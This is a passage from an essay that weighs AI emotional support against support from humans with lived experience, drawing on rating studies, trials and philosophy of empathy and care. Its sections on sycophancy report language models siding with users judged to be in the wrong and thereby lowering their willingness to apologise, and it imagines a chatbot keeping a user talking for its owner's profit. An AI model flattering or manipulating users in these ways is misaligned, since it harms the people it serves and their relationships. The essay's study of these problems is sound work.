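Findings differ on whether people still rate AI support higher once they know its source. Yin and colleagues found that the AI advantage disappeared. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that it roughly halved, falling from 0.65 to 0.27 points against the chosen members of the public and from 0.83 to 0.38 against the crisis volunteers. It reversed in Dolan's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (2026), where 84 trainee psychologists rated AI-written therapy transcripts higher when they didn't know the source and real therapists' transcripts higher when they did.

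The study of trainees should be given the least weight. It used only six transcripts, and the researchers showed the trainees similar transcripts with the labels swapped before revealing the true sources. By the end, the trainees may partly have been reacting to having been fooled. Trainee therapists also have an obvious reason to favor therapists.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, argue that the penalty for labelling advice as AI-written may be much weaker than earlier studies suggested. They took 100 pieces of advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending, half written by humans and half by GPT-4, and labelled each at random as human or AI. In two experiments, with 641 and 500 people, participants rated GPT-4's advice higher than the human advice for overall quality, understanding and motivation to help, whatever the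 label. In the first experiment, the labels made no statistically significant difference to any rating.

However, in that experiment people gave lower average ratings under the AI label than under the human label on all four qualities, whether the advice came from the AI or from humans. The researchers also excluded 288 of the original 931 participants for misremembering their instructions, which suggests that many people hardly noticed the label. When the second experiment repeated the label on every page, the AI label significantly lowered ratings of overall quality and shared emotion. The AI label therefore seems more likely to lower ratings slightly than to have no effect.

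The question about shared emotion asked whether the author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee", so it partly measured whether the author seemed to have been through something similar. It was the only one of the four ratings on which the AI's advice did not score higher. In the second experiment, people gave an average of 3.41 out of 5 for advice under the human label and 3.08 under the AI label. The second figure is surprisingly high, since an AI has no relationships to end. Festor and colleagues had chosen advice written under instructions to sound human, which may have led GPT-4 to hint at a past. People may also have rated how the text sounded without considering whether an AI could have been left by someone.

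Ratings also depend on whether the problem is physical or psychological. Carrilho, Costa Pinto and Shuqair ran two experiments and analysed reviews of health apps. People saw humans as more empathic than AI when the problem was physical, such as pain, but rated the two about equally when it was psychological distress. Carrilho and colleagues think people judge empathy for pain by whether the helper could feel something similar in their own body, and empathy for distress by what the helper says.

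If they are right, people may care more about a helper's lived experience of childbirth or chemotherapy than of guilt. But a male midwife has a body and has never given birth, and we can't tell from the distinction between humans and AI whether a woman in labour would rate him closer to a mother or to a chatbot. Looking after someone with dementia also involves both physical and emotional trouble, because a carer who lifts her husband out of the bath every day has back pain as well as guilt.

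Low expectations can make support from AI seem more effective. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 people, mostly about support after minor upsets such as a rude remark. People worried less about being judged when they believed the support came from an AI. They also expected less empathy from AI than from humans, so the AI was more likely to exceed their expectations, and they then thought its support more effective.

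A helper who has been through the same thing may face the opposite problem. Israelashvili and colleagues found that most people expect someone with a similar experience to understand them better. If the widower misreads the woman, she might be more disappointed than if the nurse had made the same mistake, and much more than if a chatbot had.

### Choosing whom to hear from

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose whether a human or an AI would reply to them, a choice researchers had made in the studies described so far. In three of their four studies, people imagined themselves in several situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and got a reply that really came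 from that source. In the fourth study, people described six situations from their own lives and later received replies to one or two of them.

The table shows how often people chose the human, and how many points higher they rated the AI's replies. The first study's figure is an average of six ratings, including how comforted people felt. The other figures are ratings of how empathic the replies seemed.

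| Situations | Who wrote the human replies | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, 152 online adults | Student research assistants | 57% | 0.89 |
| Imagined, 196 students | Student research assistants | 58% | 0.83 |
| Imagined, 195 students | People chosen for good replies, and crisis responders | 62% | 0.18 |
| Their own, 148 online adults | Strangers online | 58% | 0.26 |

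Wenger and colleagues call it a paradox that people chose the human more often but liked the AI's replies more. The preference for humans was not strong. Someone who picks the human 12 times out of 20 may just be curious about both sources, and a quarter of the people in the first and last studies chose the AI most of the time.

The AI's lead was much smaller when the human replies came from people chosen for their skill. This roughly fits the wisdom of the crowd, where an average beats most individuals but need not beat the best ones by much. But the third study also used different situations, half of them happy, so the comparison is only suggestive. The AI also had no reliable lead over the skilled writers in how authentic its replies felt or how connected people felt to the source.

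Participants also thought the AI's replies had taken more effort than the humans' replies, which goes against the idea that people prefer human empathy because they see it as harder work. Both AI and human replies were rated higher when they seemed to have taken more effort, and in two of the studies this link was clearly stronger for humans. People may have been judging effort by length or polish, and forgetting that a model produces a long reply about as easily as a short one.

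The ratings are hard to compare because people rated only replies from the source they had chosen. In the fourth study, each person rated a human's reply about a situation for which they had wanted a human, and an AI's reply about one for which they had wanted an AI. If people take their worst troubles to humans, the humans were responding to harder situations.

Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people whether they wanted to talk to a human or an AI, then assigning them a partner at random. In two experiments, 944 people discussed a recent emotional experience by text for five minutes with another participant or an AI (GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6). They all knew which kind of partner they had. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had asked for the AI.

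So Wenger and colleagues may have found higher ratings for AI partly because people had chosen it. But many people turn to a chatbot when they would rather talk to a human and can't find one. If the woman wants to talk to the widower at two in the morning and ends up with a language model, these experiments give little reason to think she will find it better than him.

Before the conversations, Shi and colleagues had asked people what they expected. On average, people expected a human to be more emotionally supportive than an AI (by 0.43 standard deviations) but also more judgmental (by 0.71). They expected equally good advice from both. Those who expected humans to be much more supportive tended to choose a human, and those who expected humans to be much more judgmental tended to choose the AI.

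People who talked to the AI became more willing to choose it again, including those who had asked for a human. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI for 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

Rubin and colleagues measured people's preference for a human reply by how long they would wait for one. Participants could get an AI's reply immediately or wait for a human's, and many chose to wait. According to *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), a news release from the Hebrew University's British supporters (BFHU), some were willing to wait days or weeks. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that those who chose to wait expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Those who chose the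 AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious.

Some participants chose to wait for a human to read what they had written, even though the human would not reply. These participants, at least, partly wanted another person to know what had happened to them, since they can't have been waiting for better words. The nurse could give the woman that as well as the widower could.

### Human, or human with the experience

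These studies compared humans with AI, but the question of lived experience requires comparing humans who have been through something with humans who haven't, and the labels did not distinguish them. A label such as "another participant" implies that the writer has feelings and a body, took some trouble over the reply and might think badly of the reader. Some readers may also assume that the writer has been through something similar, though the label leaves this open. Any of these assumptions could explain the AI penalty.

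It would help to have a study that compares an AI with human helpers, some labelled as having lived the experience and others as not having lived it. None has turned up, though one may exist. Goel and colleagues compared what carers and AI systems write but did not ask anyone to rate it. *From Dyads to Groups* (2026) cites a study by Jingbo Meng and Yue Dai of whether a supportive chatbot should disclose things about itself. That study is related, but it concerns how a chatbot should behave, not which human to turn to.

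Such an experiment could use real carers who are deciding about residential care. Each would describe their situation and get a reply with one of four labels.

| | From a human | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| **First-hand experience** | A person who moved their own spouse into care | An AI passing on what such a person wrote |
| **No first-hand experience** | A person who has never faced the decision | An AI |

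If every label went with the same words, the gap between an experienced human and an ordinary AI would split into two parts:

experienced human − AI = (experienced human − other human) + (other human − AI)

The gap between carers' ratings of the widower and the chatbot combines what presumed experience adds and what merely being human adds. If presumed experience accounted for 0.4 of a 0.5 standard deviation gap, carers would rate the nurse much closer to the chatbot than to the widower. If being human accounted for 0.4, they would rate her nearly as highly as the widower. The existing studies are compatible with either result.

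The label in the top right of the table would test whether readers value other people's experience when a machine passes it on. If carers rated support with this label as highly as support labelled as coming from an experienced human, that would mean they mainly want the experience and don't mind getting it from a machine.

The researchers should also vary who actually wrote the replies, putting each label on replies by experienced carers, by other people and by an AI. If lived experience improves the help itself, the experienced carers' replies should do better even under the wrong label. If it changes only how people receive help, the label alone should make a difference. The replies would have to leave out phrases like "when my wife moved", which would reveal the author, but removing them might also remove some of what makes the carers' replies good. A second version of the experiment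 could leave them in.

Such a study would need many participants. Zhao calculated that it takes about 137 people per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. If presumed experience accounted for half of a difference that size, detecting its effect would take about 540 people per label, or more than 2,000 carers across all four labels.

The other problem is that false labels would deceive people who are already having a hard time. The researchers could avoid this by showing the same replies to a widower and to someone who has never faced the decision, and asking each to mark the ones they would be willing to send. They could then use only replies that both had marked, and tell carers truthfully who had picked the reply for them. This would test something slightly different, because choosing a reply involves a person less than writing one, but the woman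 would at least know that a man who had moved his own wife into care had read her message and thought this was the right answer.

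## Whether well-rated support does people good

Suppose the woman writes that her husband's brother is heartless because he hasn't visited since the spring, and that she won't tell him about the care home until after the move. A helper might reply that she has every right to be angry and owes him nothing. She would probably feel understood and rate the reply highly. But the helper hasn't asked whether the brother knows how ill her husband is, and she can't mark the reply down for that if the question hasn't occurred to her. If the brother hears about the move from a neighbour, she may lose the one relative who would have visited.

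Whether the reply was competent care depends on what is good for her, and some of that becomes clear only later. So researchers have to examine both what replies contain and how people do afterwards.

### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, divide emotional support into three kinds of behaviour:

- soothing, such as telling someone that their feelings are understandable
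- reframing, such as offering another interpretation of what happened
- endorsing, which means agreeing with the person about what caused the problem or who is to blame

They collected 2,991 posts from Reddit forums where people vent or ask for advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each post once with no particular role, once as the poster's close friend, and once as the poster's therapist. Two other language models then scored 8,930 of the replies. The table shows how much each role changed the scores, in standard deviations, compared with replies written without a role.

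| Behaviour | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsing | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Both roles made the replies more soothing, but the "therapist" questioned people more, while the "friend" accepted their explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. The friend's language was no more heated, so a calm reply can still agree that the brother is heartless.

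Most readers did not seem to mind the difference, or even notice it. When 94 American adults rated replies for helpfulness from 0 to 4, the friend's averaged 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78. Asked also to look for endorsing, they identified, by majority vote, 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both marked. The sample is small, and endorsing may be hard for anyone to spot, since the trained raters agreed much less about it than about soothing.

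Chi and colleagues studied only first replies and did not follow up with anyone. They also point out that endorsing can be appropriate. If the brother has turned down four invitations, agreeing with the woman about him may simply be honest.

Lived experience can't explain the difference between the friend and the therapist, because the same model wrote both sets of replies and had no more experience in one role than the other. A one-line instruction was enough to make it question people more. A real friend might also take the woman's side out of loyalty, and the widower might do so because he fell out with his own brother. Or he might once have hidden something from a relative and regretted it, and so know exactly what to ask her.

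### Telling people what they want to hear

AI researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much. Training on people's ratings can encourage it if people prefer agreement.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the main experiments on sycophancy in personal advice, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

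Next, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version that took the user's side or one that didn't. On 7-point scales, people who had talked to the agreeable version felt about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that this group also rated the AI's replies nearly half a point higher for quality. The agreeable AI's replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which was also the problem with the reply about the brother.

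Being less willing to apologise isn't always bad, since some of these 800 people may have had nothing to apologise for. But sycophancy had larger effects in two further experiments, where participants imagined themselves in conflicts after the forum had judged someone to be in the wrong. All three experiments measured people's intentions rather than their actions.

In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The label made no significant difference to how right participants felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. So although an AI label tends to lower perceived empathy, it may not protect people from bad advice.

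Training is a more likely cause of sycophancy than a lack of lived experience. The version of the AI that disagreed with people had no lived experience of conflict either, and it disagreed because the researchers had instructed it to. No one chose the forum's members for having been through similar conflicts. They may have been franker than friends because they were strangers who would never have to face the writer.

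Helpers who have been through the same experience can be too approving or too harsh. The widower might back the woman's plan because he did the same. But Ruttan and colleagues found that people who have come through an ordeal can be unusually hard on someone who is failing to cope with it.

### Trials that followed people up

Some trials have measured whether people get better. The best known, in 2025, tested Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for mental health treatment. Tappin explains in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the participants had clinical-level symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Over four weeks, those who used Therabot improved significantly more than a control group on a waiting list.

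Critics objected that comparing Therabot with a waiting list could make it seem more effective than it is, a problem that some trials of peer support share. That comparison also can't support the suggestion, made in publicity for the trial, that Therabot rivalled human therapists. Still, the trial gives some reason to think that a helper with no lived experience can relieve symptoms, which counts against the claim that all competent care requires such experience.

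A larger trial tested Flourish, an AI app meant to keep students well rather than treat illness. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025), 486 undergraduates at three American institutions either got the app for six weeks or went on a waiting list. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that the app helped students maintain positive feelings such as calm, but seemed to do less about negative ones. It also had statistically significant but very small benefits for loneliness and the sense of belonging, with standardised coefficients of 0.03 and 0.04 for the difference in change over time.

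Neither trial compared the AI with a human helper. Both tested products designed to improve mental health, whereas the woman would probably use an ordinary chatbot.

### Following advice without feeling better

The best evidence on ordinary chatbots comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of British adults, for *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to the same model about their hobbies. Everyone filled in wellbeing questionnaires before and after the conversation, and about 95% did so again two to three weeks later.

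By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. Most people followed the advice even when it was hard to reverse or had serious consequences. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed advice about their hobbies.

Other papers sometimes give a higher figure. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 79% of participants followed the advice. That figure may come from a later version of Luettgau and colleagues' paper, because the highest comparable figure they gave in 2025 was 77.7%, for people whose personal details the model had.

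People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than people who had discussed a hobby. After two to three weeks, the groups no longer differed. The gap between them on a score combining ten questionnaires was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04), so the trial would probably have detected any sizeable benefit of the advice over a conversation about a hobby.

This doesn't show that the advice was useless. Every participant talked to an AI, so the trial can't show how they would have felt if they hadn't. Thinking about something difficult may also be worth feeling worse for an hour. And wellbeing is only part of a person's good. If the AI persuaded the woman to apply for help with care home fees, she could be thousands of pounds better off but just as unhappy three weeks later.

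No human gave advice in this trial, so we can't tell whether the AI's lack of lived experience explains the lack of benefit. The widower might not have changed anyone's wellbeing in 20 minutes either. Lack of follow-up is at least as plausible an explanation. Nobody rang the participants a week later to ask how the conversation with their boss had gone, or to suggest something else if it had gone badly. Peer support workers in the UPSIDES trial, by contrast, saw people about seven times.

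There is better evidence that missing context played a part, because the researchers randomly varied the context the model had. People were slightly more likely to follow the model's advice, and felt slightly better at the follow-up, when it had their personal details and their answers to questions about the problem. Even so, they did no better than the people who had talked about hobbies.

The trial was also safer than ordinary use because a filter checked each message and replaced any that seemed harmful before participants saw them. The researchers later judged that 0.09% of the model's messages might have been harmful. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one of these.

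People don't follow whatever an AI tells them, though. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. This is only partly reassuring, because advice can come with good reasons and still be wrong for someone whose situation the AI has misunderstood.

### Where peers and professionals disagree

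People who have been through something can also think the support they give is better than others think it is. Sim, Lee and Choo (2025), in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, asked 12 trained peer supporters to chat by text with a distressed client played by a language model. During the conversation, the supporters saw AI-written suggestions for what to say and a running display of the client's emotions. Six mental health professionals, including counsellors and a clinical psychologist, then reviewed the recordings.

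The peer supporters and the professionals both thought a system like this could be useful for training. The peer supporters engaged with the client in ways they found meaningful, but the professionals kept noticing signs of distress the peer supporters had missed and advice they had given too early.

This disagreement may partly be about what support is for. Clinicians learn to assess risk and steer a conversation towards a goal, while peer supporters learn to keep someone company and share some of their own story. However, Sim and colleagues note that peer supporters are often taught not to tell people what to do, so giving advice too early is a mistake by their own standards too.

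The study can't show that professionals would have done better, because none of them had to answer the client live, and a missed cue is easier to spot in a recording than while typing a reply. The client was also simulated, so the study couldn't test whether the support helped anyone. Still, lived experience evidently doesn't guarantee that a helper will notice when someone else is in trouble. Sim and colleagues recommend more consistent training, which seems a better remedy for missed cues than finding helpers with even more experience.

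In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts also ranked AI-written advice above the advice that Reddit users had voted to the top, both overall and for warmth and effectiveness. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. But these are ratings too, and nobody tested whether the people who had asked for advice would have been better off taking it.

People and AI give some of the same bad advice. *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (University of Bath, 2025) reports that researchers at the universities of Bath and Hong Kong found both far more likely to suggest doing something extra than giving something up. Either may suggest yoga and a journal to a worn-out carer who would be better off giving up the weekly family lunch she cooks. The widower's experience might help here if he remembers how little time he had, but if yoga got him through that year, he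 will probably recommend it.

Lived experience may also help the person seeking support. For *A Conditional Companion* (2026), Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people in the UK who have mental health conditions and had used chatbots for support. The participants found chatbots useful for everyday worries and loneliness, but not for crises, trauma or complicated social situations. They based these limits partly on their experience of therapy. Someone asking for help for the first time, as the woman may be, has less to compare a chatbot with.

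### Assuming too much about someone

A helper can sound sympathetic but misunderstand the problem. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this when people mention their identity. They took about 1,300 social media posts by people in distress, many of them suicidal, and added a sentence such as "I'm gay" or "I'm Muslim" to the beginning. Each post had 16 versions. Nine named a marginalised identity, four named a majority one such as "straight" or "Christian", two said the writer was a student or a teacher, and one was left unchanged. Six models answered every version under two sets of instructions, giving about 250,000 replies.

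The added sentence made little difference to whether the models recognised a risk of suicide or mentioned a crisis line. But if the person's identity was a marginalised one, several models were more likely to blame the distress on hardship connected with it, though nothing in the post had made that connection. A gay man who is miserable about his workload might get a kind reply about how exhausting it is to face prejudice. Anyone but the man himself could easily give that reply full marks for empathy.

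The design may exaggerate the problem. People usually mention things for a reason, so when someone opens a message about despair with "I'm gay", it makes some sense to suppose that the two are related. The versions with majority identities only partly control for this, because prejudice is a more common source of distress for gay people than for straight people. Four of the six models were also small, and larger models may handle this better. But a careful helper would still ask before offering an explanation.

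The models seem to have applied something true of a group to a person they knew very little about. A gay helper might know from his own life that work can be miserable for reasons unrelated to prejudice. But he might equally remember how much prejudice hurt him at that age, and make the same mistake with more confidence. Knowing more about the person would prevent the mistake in either case.

But people don't always know what a helper needs to hear. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios with help from either a language model or a source of their own choice. The University of Oxford reports that those using a model often didn't know which details it needed, and got both good and bad recommendations that they found hard to tell apart. The woman might never mention that her husband gets up at night, because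 she is used to it. A nurse would ask about his nights because she was trained to, and the widower might ask because his wife used to wander. A model could also ask, if its developers trained it to ask before advising.

### Compared with what

Whether support from AI does someone good also depends on what they would have done without it. Tappin makes this point about the experiments on sycophancy. In one, the researchers told the less agreeable AI to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Without the AI, few people would have taken their quarrel to someone who judged them so harshly. The human judgments in the study came from strangers on Reddit and advice columnists, but a husband or a best friend might be as sycophantic as a chatbot.

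Tappin describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes either talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the first two groups and did not fall in the others. How helpful the chatbot looks therefore depends on what it is compared with. The experiment did not include time with friends or family, which might have reduced loneliness more than talking to the chatbot or a stranger.

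An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a month of support from a chatbot improves a carer's wellbeing by 5 points. Over the same month, she would improve by 2 points with no help, 6 with a good friend and 8 with a professional. If *p* is the share of users who would otherwise have had each kind of help, the chatbot's average effect is:

*p*(no help) × (5 − 2) + *p*(friend) × (5 − 6) + *p*(professional) × (5 − 8)

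| What users would otherwise have had | No help | Friend | Professional | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly isolated carers | 70% | 20% | 10% | +1.6 |
| Mostly well-supported carers | 20% | 50% | 30% | −0.8 |

The same chatbot helps the first group and harms the second, although every user in both groups improves by 5 points and may well rate it highly. A trial that compared users with people on a waiting list would estimate its effect at 3 points or more in either group. The calculation assumes the chatbot replaces other help. If carers used it and still saw their friends, even the second group might gain.

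For the woman, the right comparison depends on the time of day. At two in the morning, the alternative to a chatbot is probably lying awake, so even mediocre support may be worth having. On Thursday evening, the alternative may be the widower. None of the trials described here compared an AI with a helper who had lived through the same thing, so they don't show which would do her more good. Tappin adds that the alternatives may change as more people use AI, since the friend she would have rung may be busy talking to a chatbot.

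## Whether a helper that feels nothing can care

At two in the morning, the woman may not mind why a chatbot is being kind to her, but she would mind if it kept her talking until four because its owner earns more from long conversations. A helper's motive matters to her because it affects what the helper does when her good conflicts with something else, such as profit, comfort or being liked. She might trust the widower and the nurse in such a conflict because she thinks they would feel bad about letting her down, but a language model may feel nothing.

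People who discuss helpers like this often mix up three claims:

- Caring for someone requires having been through what they are going through.
- Caring for someone requires having suffered in some way, though not necessarily the same way.
- Helping someone reliably requires neither.

The nurse has never had to move a husband into care, but if she worries about the woman at home and wants things to go well for the woman's sake, it would be strange to deny that she cares. This makes it hard to believe that care requires shared experience. But the nurse has suffered in other ways, so care might still require some suffering. A helper that feels nothing could care if caring only means meeting people's needs, but not if it involves emotion, as Darwall thinks.

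To decide whether she can rely on the chatbot, the woman needs to know whether a helper without feelings would keep acting for her good when its other incentives conflict with that. She can't learn this by choosing a definition of care.

### Batson's experiments

The psychologist Daniel Batson tested the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which is that empathic concern leads people to help with the ultimate goal of benefiting the other person (Batson and Shaw, 1991, *Evidence for Altruism*). Egoists hold that people ultimately help to benefit themselves. The two views are hard to test against each other because seeing someone suffer is unpleasant, so ending the suffering also brings the helper relief.

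Batson's solution was to give some people an easy way out. Someone who only wants to stop feeling bad can leave, but leaving does nothing for the person who is suffering. In the best-known experiment, from 1981, Batson and colleagues had 44 students watch "Elaine", supposedly another student, receive electric shocks while she tried to remember numbers. Elaine was really an actress on a recording. The researchers:

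1. told half the students that Elaine shared their values and interests, to raise their concern for her, and told the other half that she didn't
2. told half of each group that they only had to watch the first two rounds (easy escape), and the other half that they had to watch them all (hard escape)
3. asked each student, after the second round had visibly upset Elaine, whether she would take the remaining shocks instead

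The table shows how many students agreed.

| | Lower concern | Higher concern |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | 18% | 91% |
| Hard escape | 64% | 82% |

Students with less concern mostly left if they could, while those with more concern mostly offered to take the shocks even when they were free to go, as Batson predicted. Each group had only 11 students, but In-Mind's *Altruism* reports more than half a dozen experiments that used this logic and got consistent results.

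Egoists can reply that even an easy escape may not free a student from everything she wants to avoid, since she can walk out of the room and still feel guilty on the bus home. According to City Tech OpenLab (2021), egoists mainly argue that concerned people help to relieve their own distress, to avoid "punishment" such as guilt, or to gain a reward such as feeling good about themselves. Researchers tested these explanations too, for instance by giving people a good excuse not to help. If concerned people were only avoiding guilt, the excuse should have made them help less.

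Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), critics of Batson, accepted that his hypothesis had survived an impressive series of such tests, including tests of guilt, shame and social disapproval. But they proposed that people feel concern for those in whom they see something of themselves, so helping them isn't wholly selfless. The widower would be a good example if he sees his own worst year in the woman's situation, though his motive would be no less useful to her for being less pure.

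Nearly two-thirds of the less concerned students helped Elaine when they had to go on watching her, presumably to spare themselves, so the experiments don't show that concern is necessary for helping. Concern seems to have made help more reliable, since it kept people helping when they could have left. That would matter to the woman, because almost anyone who helps her can stop answering the phone.

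People who feel concern don't always help, either. According to City Tech OpenLab, Batson thinks that whether they do depends on how strong the concern is and how much of a burden helping would be. His experiments compared students who felt more concern with students who felt less, and all of them could feel pain and distress, so the results don't show how a helper with no feelings would behave. Such a helper might have some other motive that works just as well when leaving is easy.

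### People whose feelings and conduct come apart

Duty is the most familiar alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in the helping professions can become so used to misery that they suffer from compassion fatigue. Suppose this has happened to the nurse. She feels nothing when the woman's husband cries, but she sits with him for as long as she would have ten years ago because she thinks she owes it to him. Immanuel Kant described a similar man, whose own grief has ended his sympathy for others but who still helps them from duty. Kant thought the man's kindness had genuine moral worth only when he acted from duty alone. Even someone who disagrees with Kant can think the nurse is looking after the husband well.

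However, the nurse's sense of duty may have grown out of feelings she used to have. Someone who had never felt for anyone might never have acquired it, and philosophers have looked to psychopathy for evidence about this. In *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, Wonderly describes psychopathy as a personality disorder that combines antisocial behaviour, such as threats and repeated crime, with shallow emotions, a lack of empathy and an inability to feel guilt. Psychopaths often treat people badly, though they are rarely the sadists shown in films, and it is natural to blame their lack of empathy.

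The philosopher Jeanette Kennett, in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, challenges that explanation. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. If a lack of empathy explained why psychopaths are indifferent to morality, other people who lack empathy should be indifferent to it too.
2. Researchers have also attributed a lack of empathy to autistic people.
3. But many autistic people care a great deal about doing the right thing.
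4. So a lack of empathy can't be the explanation.

Kennett concludes, as Kant did, that moral agents most need to take reasons seriously. If she is right, a helper could be trustworthy because it cares about having good reasons for what it does, whatever it feels when someone cries.

The usual objection is to step 2. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) argues that it is far from clear that autistic people lack moral empathy, and that non-autistic people often fail to empathise with autistic people. This fits Milton's double empathy problem. Other critics distinguish two senses of "empathy": recognising that someone is upset and minding that they are. An autistic person may sometimes have trouble recognising that a friend is upset but mind very much once she knows, while a psychopath may recognise it at once and not mind. If this is roughly right,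 autistic people have the concern that psychopaths lack, and the comparison no longer shows that people can be moral without that concern. *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* also attributes different deficits to the two conditions, and uses this to explain why many autistic people are rightly held accountable for their actions while psychopaths perhaps should not be.

Psychopaths are also ambiguous evidence for the importance of feeling. Maibom (2005) argues in *Moral unreason* that their practical reasoning is impaired too, so those who base morality on reason can explain psychopaths' behaviour as well as those who base it on emotion. In addition, because clinicians diagnose psychopathy partly from antisocial behaviour, someone who felt no empathy but had always treated people decently might never be diagnosed. A study of psychopaths would then make a lack of empathy look more dangerous than it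 is.

Both groups can also suffer. Autistic people feel grief and pain, and psychopaths at least want things for themselves. So this debate is about whether a decent person needs empathy, and it does little to settle whether a helper needs to have felt anything.

### The case that AI needs feeling to be safe

Some researchers nonetheless think psychopathy is the right comparison for AI. Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, argued this in a Wall Street Journal essay, *Without Consciousness, AIs Will Be Sociopaths*. In a passage that Futurism quoted, he warned that a sociopathic machine able to make consequential decisions "would be powerfully dangerous". He also proposed a reverse Turing test, in which a computer has to tell whether it is talking to a human or another computer, on the idea that a conscious machine should understand how conscious minds interact.

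The argument rests on Graziano's attention schema theory. The brain has to control its own attention, so it keeps a simplified model of it, and Graziano thinks this model makes us believe we have an inner experience. People use the same kind of model to understand that others are aware of things. According to PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, a summary of a later podcast interview, he thinks building such models into AI could make it cooperative instead of merely compliant. He considers conscious AI safer than "zombie AI", which would act intelligently without experiencing anything.

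An obvious objection is that human psychopaths are conscious. They know that other people have minds, and some use that knowledge to manipulate them. An AI with the self-model Graziano describes might understand the woman better without wanting anything good for her. This is harder to rule out given his own view that current language models almost certainly have no genuine emotions because they lack an autonomic nervous system, which controls things like heart rate. A disembodied AI could therefore become conscious, in his sense, and still have no emotions. He may be right that it would cooperate better, but his argument doesn't show that it would be moved by anyone's suffering.

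Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, starts from a similar idea about self-models. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that companies should aspire to build AI that cares about sentient life. He thinks this may be easier than building AI that cares only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient. As support, he mentioned mirror neurons and people's empathy for animals. He thinks this empathy arises because "we model others with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves", and that using one circuit for both is most efficient.

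This is close to the simulation account, which also explains how people understand each other but not why they care. Human empathy for animals is a mixed precedent too, and Sutskever partly conceded this when he said one might argue there isn't enough of it. Later in the interview, he called it a mystery how evolution made people care about something as complicated as their standing with others. If nobody knows how that happened in people, it is hard to be confident that an efficient circuit would make it happen in an AI.

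Patel also objected that if AI systems are sentient, there may eventually be trillions of them, and humans would be a tiny minority of the beings that an AI caring about sentient life cares about. Sutskever agreed that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion, but thought it should be on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He also wanted some cap on the power of the strongest systems, because we might not like what a very powerful AI did if it pursued even a sensible goal single-mindedly.

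A third proposal goes furthest towards making AI suffer. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argued in Science Robotics that work on artificial empathy had focused on recognising emotions and displaying suitable responses, and had neglected emotion itself. They think this encourages sociopathic behaviour, and that protecting people requires AI that is "artificially vulnerable" and fully empathic. One of them, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, had outlined how to make a machine vulnerable in a 2019 paper with Kingson Man. Crable explains in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that engineers would give the AI internal variables that stand for its health, which it would try to keep in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. Damasio says an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

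A machine could behave "as if" the woman's exhaustion were harming it without feeling exhausted. So part of the proposal concerns how the machine works, and researchers can test that part without knowing whether the machine feels anything.

### A test with simulated agents

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, ran such a test on very simple simulated agents. In the simplest version, one agent controls the food and its partner has none. At each step, the first agent either eats or passes food to its partner, and the food restores the energy of whichever agent gets it. An agent with high energy has a one-in-ten chance of dropping to low energy at each step unless it gets food.

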